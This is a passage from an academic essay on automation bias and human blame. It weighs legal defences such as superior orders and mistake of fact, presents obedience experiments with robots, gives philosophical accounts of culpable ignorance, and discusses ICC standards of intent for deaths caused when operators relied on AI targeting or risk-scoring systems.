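The answer changes if someone with authority orders others to act on the system's output. Suppose a colonel orders gun crews to fire on any coordinate that the system rates above 90%. The order comes from the colonel, whom the crews have a duty to obey, and the system only supplies the coordinates. For these crews the output is no longer really a recommendation, because they have no right to reject it.

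Whether the crew need the superior-orders defence depends on what went wrong. If the colonel's order was lawful and the system made a rare factual error, the crew can plead mistake of fact instead. If the colonel had dropped checks that the law requires, the order was unlawful. The crew could then have the defence if they did not know the order was unlawful and it was not manifestly so. The colonel would have to answer for the attack.

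Walker-Munro distinguishes unlawful orders, which soldiers don't have to obey, from merely negligent ones, which carry a high risk. An order to rely on a badly tested system might be negligent without being unlawful. A gunner who doubted the system could then have a duty to use it anyway, which is a strong reason to blame the officer rather than the gunner. Walker-Munro doesn't think autonomous systems will abolish the duty to disobey. He expects that soldiers will have to learn how the systems produce their recommendations, and that commanders will have to make sure someone has verified the information behind an order.

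A more cautious colonel might tell the crews that every decision is theirs, then reprimand anyone who rejects a coordinate. Officially the system still only advises, and under Shany and Shereshevsky's formal test the crews are free to choose. But the Al Hassan judges' definition includes implied demands. Langmack argues that in rebel groups the threat of punishment matters more than formal recognition, and that reasoning also favours finding an order here. If everyone in the unit understands that rejecting a coordinate leads to a reprimand, a court could reasonably find that the colonel had ordered them to follow the system.

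Under this reasoning, not every workplace incentive should count as an order. An employer who disciplines staff for careless overrides is asking them to use their judgment well. An implied order is more plausible if the employer penalises correct overrides, or questions every override but never an acceptance. Records of who had to explain their decisions, and when, would be better evidence than the wording of the policy.

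| | The system only advises | A superior orders staff to follow it | An employer penalises overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose order is it? | Nobody's | The superior's | Possibly the employer's, by implication |
| Is there a duty to obey? | No | Yes, in a military or similar hierarchy | Not on paper |
| Can the person be unaware that the act is unlawful? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not if they saw the problem and gave in |
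| What might be manifestly unlawful? | The act, given what the person could see | The order to follow the system | The practice of punishing overrides |
| Could the superior-orders defence apply? | No | Yes, if the order was unlawful but not manifestly so | Only if a court finds an implied order and a duty to obey it |

A defendant in the third row who says "I knew it was wrong, but they would have disciplined me" has admitted to knowing, and Article 33 excuses only people who did not know. Their remaining plea would be duress, but a reprimand or a lost promotion falls well short of the danger that duress requires. A judge might still take the threat of discipline into account in sentencing.

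### Doctors, judges and the cost of disagreeing

American doctors who use NarxCare face pressures of this kind. A press report in the AI Incident Database says that NarxCare's maker insists its scores are not meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis, but that doctors ignore them "at their peril". Nearly every state uses the company's software to run its prescription database. Most states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the database when they prescribe controlled drugs, and they can lose their licences if they don't. In some states, police can see the records and use them to prosecute doctors as well as patients.

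Jennifer Oliva, a specialist in health law, explains in UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* why doctors fear prescribing opioids. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that registers doctors to prescribe these drugs, can suspend a doctor who prescribes a lot of them. The doctor may also lose their livelihood or face criminal charges. Oliva calls these "pretty serious motives" for not prescribing opioids unless absolutely necessary.

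This caution harms patients. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes Amirault, a 34-year-old woman who has had chronic pain for years and gets some relief from the opioid Percocet. Doctors had refused her the drug before, but nobody had mentioned a Narx Score. She is convinced that her scores have harmed her care and suspects that her surgeries and her many doctors count against her. She may be right, but a patient in her position has little chance of proving it.

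A doctor who refuses such a patient because of a high score can't say that the law required it, because the legal duty is to *consult* the database. A doctor who reads the score, examines the patient and prescribes anyway has fulfilled that duty. The penalties that Oliva describes are for prescribing too much. A high score makes a prescription look riskier to defend, so a doctor who refuses is protecting themselves, not obeying an order. That is understandable and may reduce the blame.

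The pressure is also only towards prescribing less. The DEA won't suspend a doctor for prescribing too little, so a doctor who wants to stay out of trouble has a reason to accept high scores without checking them and to doubt low ones. Lawmakers and agencies created that imbalance, so they deserve part of the blame if patients go without treatment, and they could owe those patients an explanation even though they never ordered the refusal.

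Judges and lawyers have an even weaker claim to have obeyed an order. The Canadians in the survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite used risk-assessment tools they doubted because they wanted cover for their decisions, and wanting cover is not evidence of an order. Nobody may order an independent judge to reach a particular decision, so the judge has no superior in the sense Article 33 requires. A judge who doubts a score and follows it anyway also has a weaker defence than a soldier who sincerely believed what his commander told him.

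### Experiments on obeying machines

People may still react to a machine as if it were a superior. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) tested this with a shortened version of Milgram's experiment. Forty participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner in the next room. A professor instructed 20 of them, and a humanoid robot instructed the other 20. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten shock buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

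The match is weak evidence, because the experiment could hardly have found a difference between the robot and the professor. With 20 people in a group, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. For ethical reasons, the buttons also stopped at a supposed 150 volts, half the level at which the first of Milgram's men refused to go on. If people would obey a professor for longer than a robot, most of the difference might appear only at higher voltages.

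SWPS University reports that in a later experiment there, 63% of participants obeyed a robot supervisor, compared with 75% who obeyed a human one, and that people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. But the participants were doing dull work tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether they would refuse to hurt someone.

Both experiments used direct instructions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a recommendation in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Other participants first heard answers from what they believed was an AI, with or without a sentence or two of reasons, or joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. In 12 of the dilemmas, the AI or the actors chose an option that went against accepted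 moral norms.

Participants conformed more to the AI's answers when these came with reasons. On an index where a lower score meant more conformity, they averaged 1.56 with the bare AI answers, 1.23 with the reasoned ones and 1.12 with the human majority. The reasons were brief appeals to principles such as minimising harm, and the "AI" was a set of recordings that a researcher played. The effect of giving reasons fits the idea that a recommendation influences people mainly by guiding their beliefs, since the AI had no authority over anyone and could not punish them. But the dilemmas were hypothetical and thoughtful people disagree about them, so moving towards the AI's answer is very different from harming someone on its advice.

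People can follow a machine's guidance even when it looks absurd. Science in Poland mentions research on evacuating a burning building. A robot directed people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them went, risking their own safety rather than a stranger's.

None of this shows that people accept a machine's authority in its own right. In the shock experiment, a university had put the robot in charge, and participants could reasonably assume that responsible people had approved its instructions. They may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. If so, they were more like the gun crews whose colonel told them to follow the system than like a reviewer whose software only offers advice.

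### Why accuracy is not authority

Estlund argues that a jailer should carry out a fair court's sentence even if he believes the prisoner is innocent. A reviewer might say that they should likewise follow the recommendations of a system with an excellent record. This has some merit, because one reason to obey superiors is that they often know more, and a reviewer who overrides a very accurate system can easily add more errors than they remove.

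But accuracy only gives the reviewer a reason to *believe* an output, and better evidence can defeat that reason. If the soldier can read the word "museum" over the door, the system's 99% success rate no longer matters, because the sign is better evidence about this building. The jailer's reason, by contrast, is supposed to hold even when he disagrees. An appeal to accuracy therefore fails in the clearest cases of strong automation bias, where the reviewer has seen good evidence that the system is wrong, though it is stronger when the reviewer has only a hunch.

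Accuracy alone does not give a recommendation authority. A company's software might judge guilt more accurately than juries do, but a jailer who kept an acquitted prisoner locked up because the software classed her as guilty would still be acting outrageously. The jury's verdict binds the jailer because the jury has a role in a legal system that gave the prisoner a hearing. The software has no such role unless somebody with authority gives it one.

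An accurate answer may also leave open the main question of whether to act on it. A perfect targeting system would have correctly classified Orwell's enemy soldier as a lawful target, but Orwell still had to decide whether to shoot a man who was holding up his trousers.

A legitimate organisation could decide that its staff should follow a system, perhaps because honest tests showed that their overrides did more harm than good. On Estlund's argument, the staff might then have a duty to comply, even in some cases where the system was wrong. They would owe that duty to the organisation, and its force would depend on how carefully the organisation had tested the system and whether anyone could challenge the result. Jovchevski and colleagues object that people who treat a system's outputs as a higher authority compromise their duty to exercise human judgment. That criticism is fair when a reviewer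 gives up their judgment voluntarily, but much less fair when an employer has taken the decision away from its staff. An employer that does this can't go on describing its staff as the human check on the system.

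## When relying on a system is right, excusable or blameworthy

It can be right to follow a system that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people whose benefits caseworkers stop were entitled to keep them, and that a computer system would reduce this number to 40. If nothing else changed, a policy of following the system would save 60 people from wrongly losing their income. The other 40 would still suffer, but an agency with no better option could justify the policy even to them. This does not mean that a caseworker is justified in accepting every recommendation.

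### When a good record is not enough

Suppose the system recommends stopping payments to people who seem to have undeclared wages, and 4% of its recommendations are wrong. One warning sign is a slight difference between the name on the wage record and the name on the claim, which may mean that the system has confused two people. The names differ in 60% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones. For 1,000 recommendations, this gives:

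| | Names match | Names differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 912 | 48 | 960 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Chance that it is wrong | 1.7% | 33.3% | 4% |

Once the reviewer sees that the names differ, the chance that the recommendation is wrong rises from 4% to 24 in 72, or one in three. It is still twice as likely to be right as wrong, so a reviewer who only wanted to be right more often than not would stop the payment.

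But the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let *B* be the benefit of stopping a payment that should stop, and *H* the harm of stopping one that should continue. If the names differ and the reviewer stops the payment, the average result is

(2/3)*B* − (1/3)*H*

Leaving the payment alone produces neither the benefit nor the harm, so stopping it does more harm than good on average if *H* is more than twice *B*. An overpayment costs the agency some money, while an honest claimant who loses their income may lose their home, so the harm could easily be that large. Following the system would then be wrong even though it is probably correct about this claimant. When the names match, following the system would be wrong only if the harm were more than 57 times the benefit (912 ÷ 16).

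In this calculation, public savings can offset private losses. Someone who thinks innocent people have a right not to lose their income for the sake of savings would refuse to stop the payment even at a lower chance of error.

The reviewer may also be able to phone the claimant. If a call would settle the matter, calling is better than stopping the payment immediately if it costs less than a third of *H*, and better than leaving the payment alone if it costs less than two thirds of *B*. Reviewers who have a specific reason to doubt a recommendation can therefore seldom justify accepting it if a short call would have resolved the doubt. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, so they had much less opportunity to find out more.

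*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people treat a system's output as a "contributory reason", which they weigh together with the rest of their evidence. It rejects "AI preemptionism", the view that the output of a sufficiently expert system should replace a person's own reasons. The benefits example supports the paper's proposal, because a reviewer who considered only the output would ignore a fact that makes an error eight times as likely.

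A preemptionist could reply that people are bad at recognising useful warning signs. If the names also differed in 20% of the correct cases, a difference would mean only an 11% chance of error, and a reviewer who reacted strongly to it could easily do more harm than good. This is a good reason to give weak signs little weight, but not to ignore strong ones.

### Failing to look and deferring after looking

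A reviewer who has no justification may still have an excuse. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the two forms of automation bias are wrong for different reasons, and they associate the weak form, in which the reviewer never looks at the contrary evidence, with negligence. A caseworker who doesn't compare the names means no harm, but exposes claimants to a risk that a little care would have avoided. The caseworker should have known better, because the evidence was available and checking it was part of the job.

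Strong automation bias is different because the reviewer has attended to the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call it epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. A caseworker who notices the different names but stops the payment because "the system knows best" is deferring in this way.

They think deference can be rational if a system reliably does much better than people at a task whose results people can't check, or could check only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. Human intervention may even be undesirable in such cases. They criticise people who follow a recommendation despite having seen evidence that shows, or should show them, that it is wrong.

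Whether strong automation bias is worse than failing to check at all depends on what the reviewer was thinking. A caseworker who realises that the claimant may be the wrong person and stops the payment anyway has knowingly taken a risk with someone else's income, which is close to recklessness. If the caseworker honestly takes a different spelling of the claimant's name for a typing error, that is poor judgment, but it may deserve less blame than a colleague's failure to open the file.

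### The arguments from autonomy and duty

Jovchevski and colleagues' first objection to strong automation bias is that it undermines the operator's autonomy, or ability to act on their own beliefs and values. They imagine a radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily. Both are well-established warning signs, so the radiologist concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. The radiologist still discharges the patient without follow-up, because the system has more authority. They argue that the radiologist is not acting autonomously, because the discharge contradicts the radiologist's own judgment.

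They admit that this argument covers only people who are confident in their judgment. An unsure radiologist who sincerely believes that the system is the better judge acts consistently by following it. For these cases, they appeal to the radiologist's ability to revise that belief. One mistake need not reduce trust in a generally reliable system. But a radiologist who repeatedly gives up correct judgments for the system's wrong ones, and trusts it as much as ever, may have stopped responding to evidence. This assumes that radiologists find out what happened to the patients they discharged, since otherwise they may not know about their mistakes.

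Jovchevski and colleagues make another version of the argument about the workplace. They think that people can stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide, especially if they have to write a long justification whenever they disagree with the system. People also get less practice at making judgments, and many already regard computers as objective. In a 1998 study by Dijkstra and others, 84 students judged the same reasoning to be more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser.

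None of this seems to be a reason to blame the operator. A patient who goes home with an undiagnosed cancer has a complaint about their treatment, not about the radiologist's autonomy. If an employer's rules have destroyed the radiologist's confidence, that seems to excuse the radiologist rather than count against them. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves treat autonomy as an ethical matter of how a person should live, which they distinguish from the moral question of what people owe to others.

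Their argument from duty is more relevant to blame. When lives or other basic interests are at stake, organisations keep a person in the loop so that someone will consider whether the particular act is permissible. That person owes those affected a justification based on the facts of their case. A reviewer who says "I saw evidence that it was wrong, but the system is usually reliable" has given a reason for trusting the system without addressing those facts. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a reviewer's error of this kind more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system that openly had the power to decide. This is plausible to the extent that having a reviewer leads people to expect human judgment.

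A system's record is itself evidence about the case and can sometimes outweigh contrary evidence. The argument would go too far if it implied otherwise. If an error would only delay a payment by a day, a caseworker who sees that the names differ could reasonably follow the system and explain why. Jovchevski and colleagues allow this, provided the caseworker has thought critically about the decision. The caseworker must therefore weigh the contrary evidence but may still follow the system.

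### When an unsure reviewer should defer

An anonymous reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' paper objected that it seems rational for people who are unsure to trust a system that has served them well. If so, strong automation bias would cover only people who are sure the system is wrong but follow it anyway, and there may be hardly any of them.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply with their example of the loan officer, whose uncertainty was no reason to trust a system that the officer knew had too little data on people with irregular incomes. But whether it is rational to defer also depends on how good the reviewer's own judgment is. Suppose an officer and a system each classify applicants as safe or risky. The officer is right 70% of the time, the system is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. There are two ways for them to disagree:

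- The system is right and the officer is wrong in 0.96 × 0.30 = 28.8% of all cases.
- The officer is right and the system is wrong in 0.04 × 0.70 = 2.8% of all cases.

The system is therefore right in about 91% of their disagreements (28.8 ÷ 31.6), and an officer with no other information should usually defer. But if the system is right about only 70% of applicants with irregular incomes, the officer and the system are equally likely to be right when they disagree about one. The system's overall record of 96% is then no reason to prefer its answer. The loan officer's mistake was to rely on that overall record for applicants the system was poorly equipped to judge.

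Jovchevski and colleagues also rely too much on hindsight. They count pathologists as strongly biased if they replaced correct estimates with the AI's wrong ones, but others in the same experiment replaced wrong estimates with the AI's and became more accurate. If both groups deferred for the same reason, their results differed only by luck. A fair judgment of blame depends on what each person knew at the time.

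Deference to a system can be reasonable and still go wrong, as it did when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computing, two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the Vincennes's identification of it as military, because they thought the ship's sophisticated Aegis combat system gave her crew information that they themselves lacked.

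The captains had some reason to think that the Vincennes's crew was better informed. That could justify doubting their own identification, but not keeping it to themselves, because a radio message would have taken little effort and might have led the crew to check again. If Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew had rejected a correct output from Aegis, the captains trusted the system but deferred to a crew that had ignored it.

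### Ignorance that is the reviewer's own fault

A caseworker who never compared the names may truthfully say, "I didn't know the system could confuse two people." Ignorance is one of the most common excuses, but it is less convincing if the person is to blame for it. Talbert (2013) describes a doctor who prescribes the wrong treatment while sincerely trying to provide the best care. Whether she avoids blame depends partly on whether she was to blame for her mistaken belief.

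Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is to blame for it, and they call the earlier act or omission that caused it a "benighting act". For a reviewer, that might be skipping a training session, ignoring a notice about a known fault or failing to ask what the system's score means. Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, describes a lifeguard who leaves her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the instructions for resuscitating infants. Later, she pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and uses the procedure for adults, and the infant dies when the correct procedure would have saved it.

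Anne is to blame for leaving the training, but philosophers disagree about whether she is also to blame for failing to save the infant. Smith (1983) distinguishes three positions. On the liberal position, culpable ignorance fully excuses the later act. On the moderate position it partly excuses the act, and on the conservative position it does not excuse it at all.

Liberals point out that Anne wanted only to save the child. If people deserve blame only for acts that come from bad motives, she doesn't deserve blame for the rescue. Goodrich defends the moderate position by arguing that a wrong act can be enough to make someone blameworthy unless they have an excuse. When we assess the excuse, we can look beyond the wrong act, so Anne's good intentions at the pool need not excuse her completely.

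Luck is a problem for the moderate position. Suppose two caseworkers skip the same training session, and only one of them later stops an innocent person's benefits as a result. Liberals can blame them equally, while moderates have to say that the unlucky one is to blame for more. But most people would expect that caseworker to apologise for the lost income as well as the missed session, which the moderate position explains more easily.

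Yates (2025), in *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, argues that blame for an act done in ignorance does not always depend on blame for the ignorance. On this view, a reviewer can be to blame even if nobody could have predicted exactly what they would fail to learn. For example, a caseworker who skipped training may have had no way to foresee that it would cover similar names, but can still be to blame for wrongly stopping a payment because they could have foreseen that untrained staff would make some errors of that kind.

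Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, uses the standard example of a drunk driver who hits a child. The driver may have had little awareness or control at that moment, but was responsible for losing them. Porter notes that a driver can be responsible both for getting drunk and for deciding to drive drunk. Similarly, a caseworker who resolves to approve every recommendation unread for a week has chosen both to be ignorant and to act in ignorance.

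Porter argues that someone who delegates a decision to a machine can be blameworthy even without negligence, if their purpose in delegating did not justify the risk to others. Porter is writing about systems that take over decisions from people, but a caseworker who approves recommendations without reading them has in effect delegated the decision too. Clearing a backlog of emergency payments might justify some risk to claimants, but wanting to go home early would not.

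### When nobody decided to stop checking

Automation complacency often develops without any decision to be careless. Reviewers may check slightly less each month because the system keeps turning out to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out an argument, originally by Michael Zimmerman, that would excuse most of these people. On this argument, people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which means they must have caused it by an earlier act that they knew was wrong. If they did not know that the earlier act was wrong, the same test applies to that ignorance. Since people seldom knowingly do wrong, few ignorant wrongdoers are blameworthy on this view.

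Most philosophers think this argument excuses too many people. Alexander Guerrero replies that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, because possible harm is a reason for restraint. A caseworker who knows that some recommendations are wrong, and that wrong ones cost people their income, can be unsure in this way without deciding to be careless.

Other philosophers hold that people can be blameworthy because they should and could have known better. In an example by George Sher, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone for only a few minutes, but a dispute at the school takes hours and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She meant no harm and did nothing wrong by leaving the dog for a moment. Many people still blame her, because she could have remembered and the dispute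 was not overwhelming enough to excuse her. *Vigilance and Control* likewise explains many unwitting omissions as failures to meet a standard of vigilance that the person could have met.

This seems the best account of complacency, which is also a failure of vigilance. But it doesn't justify blaming reviewers who could not have done better. A caseworker can't compare the names in every file if they have 200 to approve in an hour, and can't act on what they notice if their screen offers only an "approve" button.

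In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked participants to oversee an AI system while decision support limited them to six, four, two or one possible interventions. Participants with fewer choices did not assign more responsibility to the AI or its developer. This suggests that an overseer who has lost the power to choose can't count on others to blame whoever took it away, although people's opinions do not settle who is responsible.

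### Whether a bias that nearly everyone has can be blameworthy

Reviewers may also argue that anyone would have made the same mistake, and it can seem unfair to blame someone for a weakness that nearly everybody shares. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, all but one of the students with an automated aid followed at least one of its wrong directives.

Sripada (2019), in *The Fallibility Paradox*, gives the best case for this view. A woman called Fei performs 1,000 trials of the Stroop task, in which the names of colours appear in ink of other colours and she must respond to either the word or the ink while ignoring the other. She tries as hard as she can and makes four errors. Almost nobody completes such a long test without a mistake, whatever reward they are offered. Sripada thinks it would be wrong to hold Fei morally responsible for her errors, because she could not have avoided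 making a few.

If someone has a 99.6% chance of success on each trial, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. A reviewer who checks carefully for years and misses a single error therefore has a very good excuse.

But Fei's excuse depends on how much effort she made and how rare her errors were, not on how many people make them. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong directives because they did not check the instruments, and they were far from the limits of human attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so the bias may be very common without being inevitable.

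Knowing about a common weakness can also create a duty to guard against it. Everybody gets tired, so drivers are expected to take breaks on long journeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computing describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, when worms were still new. It spread much faster than he expected. People could reasonably disagree then about whether he had been negligent, but few would accept the same excuse today. Professionals who have learned about automation bias have less excuse for taking no precautions against it.

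But those precautions have to be available and effective. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, a general warning about AI errors made almost no difference. A caseworker can decide to compare names before accepting a recommendation, but usually can't redesign the screen or reduce the number of cases. If a bias is predictable and reviewers can't correct it themselves, that is a reason to blame the people who can.

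### Relying on guidance that nobody can inspect

Some recommendations come from systems so complex that nobody can explain a particular output. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira argues that it can still be appropriate to follow them, because people already rely on much guidance they don't understand. Patients follow medical advice based on science they can't assess, and courts that lack the relevant expertise sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a "division of deliberative labour".

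A child can avoid being burned by understanding that a stove is hot, or by obeying a parent who says not to touch it. Ferreira calls the first "knowing conformity" and the second "mere conformity". The obedient child is just as safe without knowing the reason for the rule. Mere conformity is worthwhile when it achieves a good result systematically rather than by luck.

Ferreira applies this to a bank manager who considers loans for small businesses with too little financial history for a normal credit score. An algorithm compares each applicant with past borrowers, using many details such as customer reviews. No one can explain why it puts an applicant in a particular risk category. If its categories are right often enough, the bank and its customers can still benefit from using it. Ferreira argues that people who refuse to rely on anything they don't understand "choose failure over success".

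This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks reviewers must always understand a recommendation before they accept it. But Ferreira assumes that the system works, and holds that people can judge an inscrutable system only by its results. Those results can be hard to obtain. A bank, for example, seldom learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a manager could see an excellent repayment record while the algorithm was turning away many good businesses.

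A system can also do well for reasons that will not hold in new cases. Ferreira notes that some algorithms for diagnosing skin cancer treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of the disease, because photographs of cancerous lesions more often included one. Someone who merely conforms cannot foresee this kind of failure. Ferreira also accepts that mere conformity is not enough where understanding is part of the aim, as in education and perhaps in legal judgments. The argument does not defend deliberate secrecy by a company, such as a refusal to disclose how a risk score works.

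Whether a person can simply follow a recommendation also depends on their role. A patient can take a pill on trust, but a pharmacist whose job is to check the prescription can't use trust as an excuse for missing an obvious error. A bank manager employed only to carry out an algorithm's decisions may have done nothing wrong by following them, but if the bank tells applicants that the manager reviews every decision, a manager who simply follows the algorithm has not done the job.

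Reviewers can do much of their job without understanding the system. A bank manager can check that the algorithm used the right applicant's accounts, and a caseworker can compare the name on a wage record with the name on a claim. A caseworker who didn't compare the names can't excuse this by saying that nobody understands the algorithm.

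## Mistake of fact and intent in war-crimes law

A reviewer can be to blame for trusting a system without being guilty of a war crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and someone who sincerely believes a wrong recommendation usually has neither. Coco tests this with a variant of the Patriot incident in which the aircraft was civilian. The case has to be hypothetical because nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon system (AWS) or an AI targeting system, according to Bo (2025) in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

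### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Suppose the aircraft descending over Kuwait that night was an airliner. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the crew fired, and everyone on board died. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (ICC) might charge the operator with intentionally attacking civilians. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operator directed an attack, that its object was civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the operator intended civilians to be its object.

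An operator who approves a launch seems to direct an attack, although Coco treats even this as an assumption. An operator who merely fails to stop a system in automatic mode less clearly directs one. Bo notes that lawyers are unsure whether an attack caused by a system's failure is the user's act. She expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions as soldiers increasingly supervise machines instead of firing weapons themselves.

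The charge would fail on the mental element. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the accused must normally have acted with both intent and knowledge, which apply differently to different parts of a crime:

- *Conduct*, such as firing: the person must mean to do it.
- *A consequence*, such as a death: the person must mean to cause it, or be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.
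- *A circumstance*, such as a target's being civilian: the person must be aware that it exists.

The operator meant to fire and meant to destroy the object on the screen, but was not aware that it was an airliner.

Even an operator who had some doubts might escape this charge. In 2009, ICC judges considering the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, held that awareness must be close to certainty, so it is not enough to foresee that something may happen and go ahead anyway. An operator who thought there was a one in five chance that the object was an airliner could lack the required knowledge, though most people would think it terrible to fire on those odds. Judges have been more flexible about evidence. In two later Congolese cases, they accepted that an attack's indiscriminate nature can help prove an intent to hit civilians. Coco points out that the accused must still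 have known, at least, that civilians were in the area.

Another possible charge is launching an attack while knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is clearly excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. This crime concerns harm to civilians near a military target, so it does not fit an airliner that the crew mistook for the target. It would fit better if the missile had been real and the display had not shown an airliner flying close behind it.

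The prosecutor could not then succeed by arguing that any competent crew would have known about the airliner. As Coco explains, footnote 37 of the court's *Elements of Crimes*, which breaks each crime into its parts, requires the accused to have actually judged that the harm would be excessive. This is an exception to the court's general rule, under which the accused need not have made such value judgments personally. A crew who believed the sky behind the missile was empty expected no civilian deaths, so they made no such judgment.

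### Sincere but unreasonable beliefs

Article 32 of the Rome Statute allows a defence of mistake of fact if the mistake negates the mental element of the crime. Some scholars think the provision is redundant, because a prosecutor who can't prove the mental element has already lost. This reading helps to explain why the mistake need not be reasonable. Article 30 is about what the operator knew, and even an unreasonable mistake can mean that the operator lacked the required knowledge.

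A mistake of fact is a defence only if it means the operator lacked the intent the crime requires. An operator who deliberately fires at one airliner and hits another has made a mistake, but still intended to kill civilians. An operator who knows a target is an airliner but accepts the label "valid target" is mistaken about the law, not the facts.

The belief must also be honest, and its unreasonableness can be evidence that the operator did not really hold it. Suppose the display showed an object flying level at an airliner's speed along a published air route and identifying itself as a civilian aircraft. If the operator claimed to have thought it was a missile, the judges might not believe the claim. They could convict the operator if they concluded that the claim was false, but not because the belief was careless.

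Research on automation bias could help either side in this argument. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that an ordinary person can accept a plainly wrong output in good faith. But the Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk scores they doubted show that people can follow a system without believing it. An operator's words and actions at the time would be better evidence of what they believed than either study. For example, an operator who told a colleague, just before firing, that the target looked like an airliner would find it very hard to plead an honest mistake.

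### Lower standards of fault

Other courts and national laws can convict people on less than the ICC's usual intent and knowledge. The lower the standard, the less automation bias helps the accused:

| Mental element | What the prosecutor must show | Effect of automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | The operator knew the aircraft was civilian and meant to attack it | Helps the accused, if the belief was sincere |
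| Wilful blindness | The operator realised it was very probably civilian and avoided checking in order to deny knowing | Usually helps, because someone who trusts the system has no such suspicion |
| Recklessness | The operator realised it might be civilian and accepted that risk | Helps an operator who had no doubts, but not one who had doubts and fired anyway |
| Negligence | A reasonable operator would have recognised and avoided the risk | Usually hurts, because excessive trust may itself be the failure of care |
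| None (strict liability) | The operator attacked and the victims were civilians | Makes no difference to guilt |

The legal scholar Tim McFarland suggests that judges could stretch the ICC's requirement of knowledge by treating a wilfully blind operator as knowing that the target was civilian. Coco notes that no ICC judgment has adopted this reading, and that the operator might still lack the intent to attack civilians. The reading would also cover few people with automation bias. An operator who switches off a camera for fear of seeing an airliner is wilfully blind, but one who ignores the camera because the computer is usually right is only complacent.

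The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, in cases such as that of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It followed a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. On this test, an operator who fired despite seeing a one-in-five chance that the target was an airliner could be guilty. But Coco observes that automation bias can prevent a person from noticing the risk at all, and an operator who never doubted the computer could not be found reckless.

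The law is less clear about how specific the operator's doubt has to be. Everyone knows that machines sometimes fail, and if that were enough, a soldier would be reckless whenever a weapon malfunctioned. Coco suggests that recklessness could cover operators who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and had reasons to be more cautious. A Patriot crew would have had such a reason if officers had explained that about half of the system's missile alarms were likely to be false. The Army instead trained the real crews to trust the system, which would be good evidence that they were not reckless.

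This standard can favour operators who check less. An operator who opens a second screen, sees signs of an airliner and fires anyway may be reckless, but one who never opens the screen may have no doubts and so be innocent. An operator who mainly wants to avoid prosecution therefore has a reason not to look, although avoiding the screen for that purpose could come close to wilful blindness.

A negligence standard removes most of that advantage, because it covers risks the accused did not notice. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal laws, requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The ICRC commentary excludes ordinary negligence from the crime of attacking civilians, but Coco notes that a country could include it in its own war-crimes laws.

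"I trusted the screen too much" is a defence to a charge of intentional killing, though it comes close to admitting negligence. But the standard for negligence is a reasonable operator in the same circumstances, who might also have trusted the screen with one minute to decide and no reply from the aircraft. If most well-trained crews would have fired, it would be hard to call this crew's conduct negligent, let alone grossly negligent.

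### The dispute between Heller and Bo

The ICC's standard is so demanding that the court will be unable to convict anyone for some civilian deaths. Critics of autonomous weapons call this an "accountability gap". Heller (2023), a professor of international law and an adviser to the ICC prosecutor, accepts that the gap exists but denies that machines created it. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance is not a war criminal if he genuinely believed it was an enemy tank. The same is true of a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral if he genuinely believed they were Taliban fighters.

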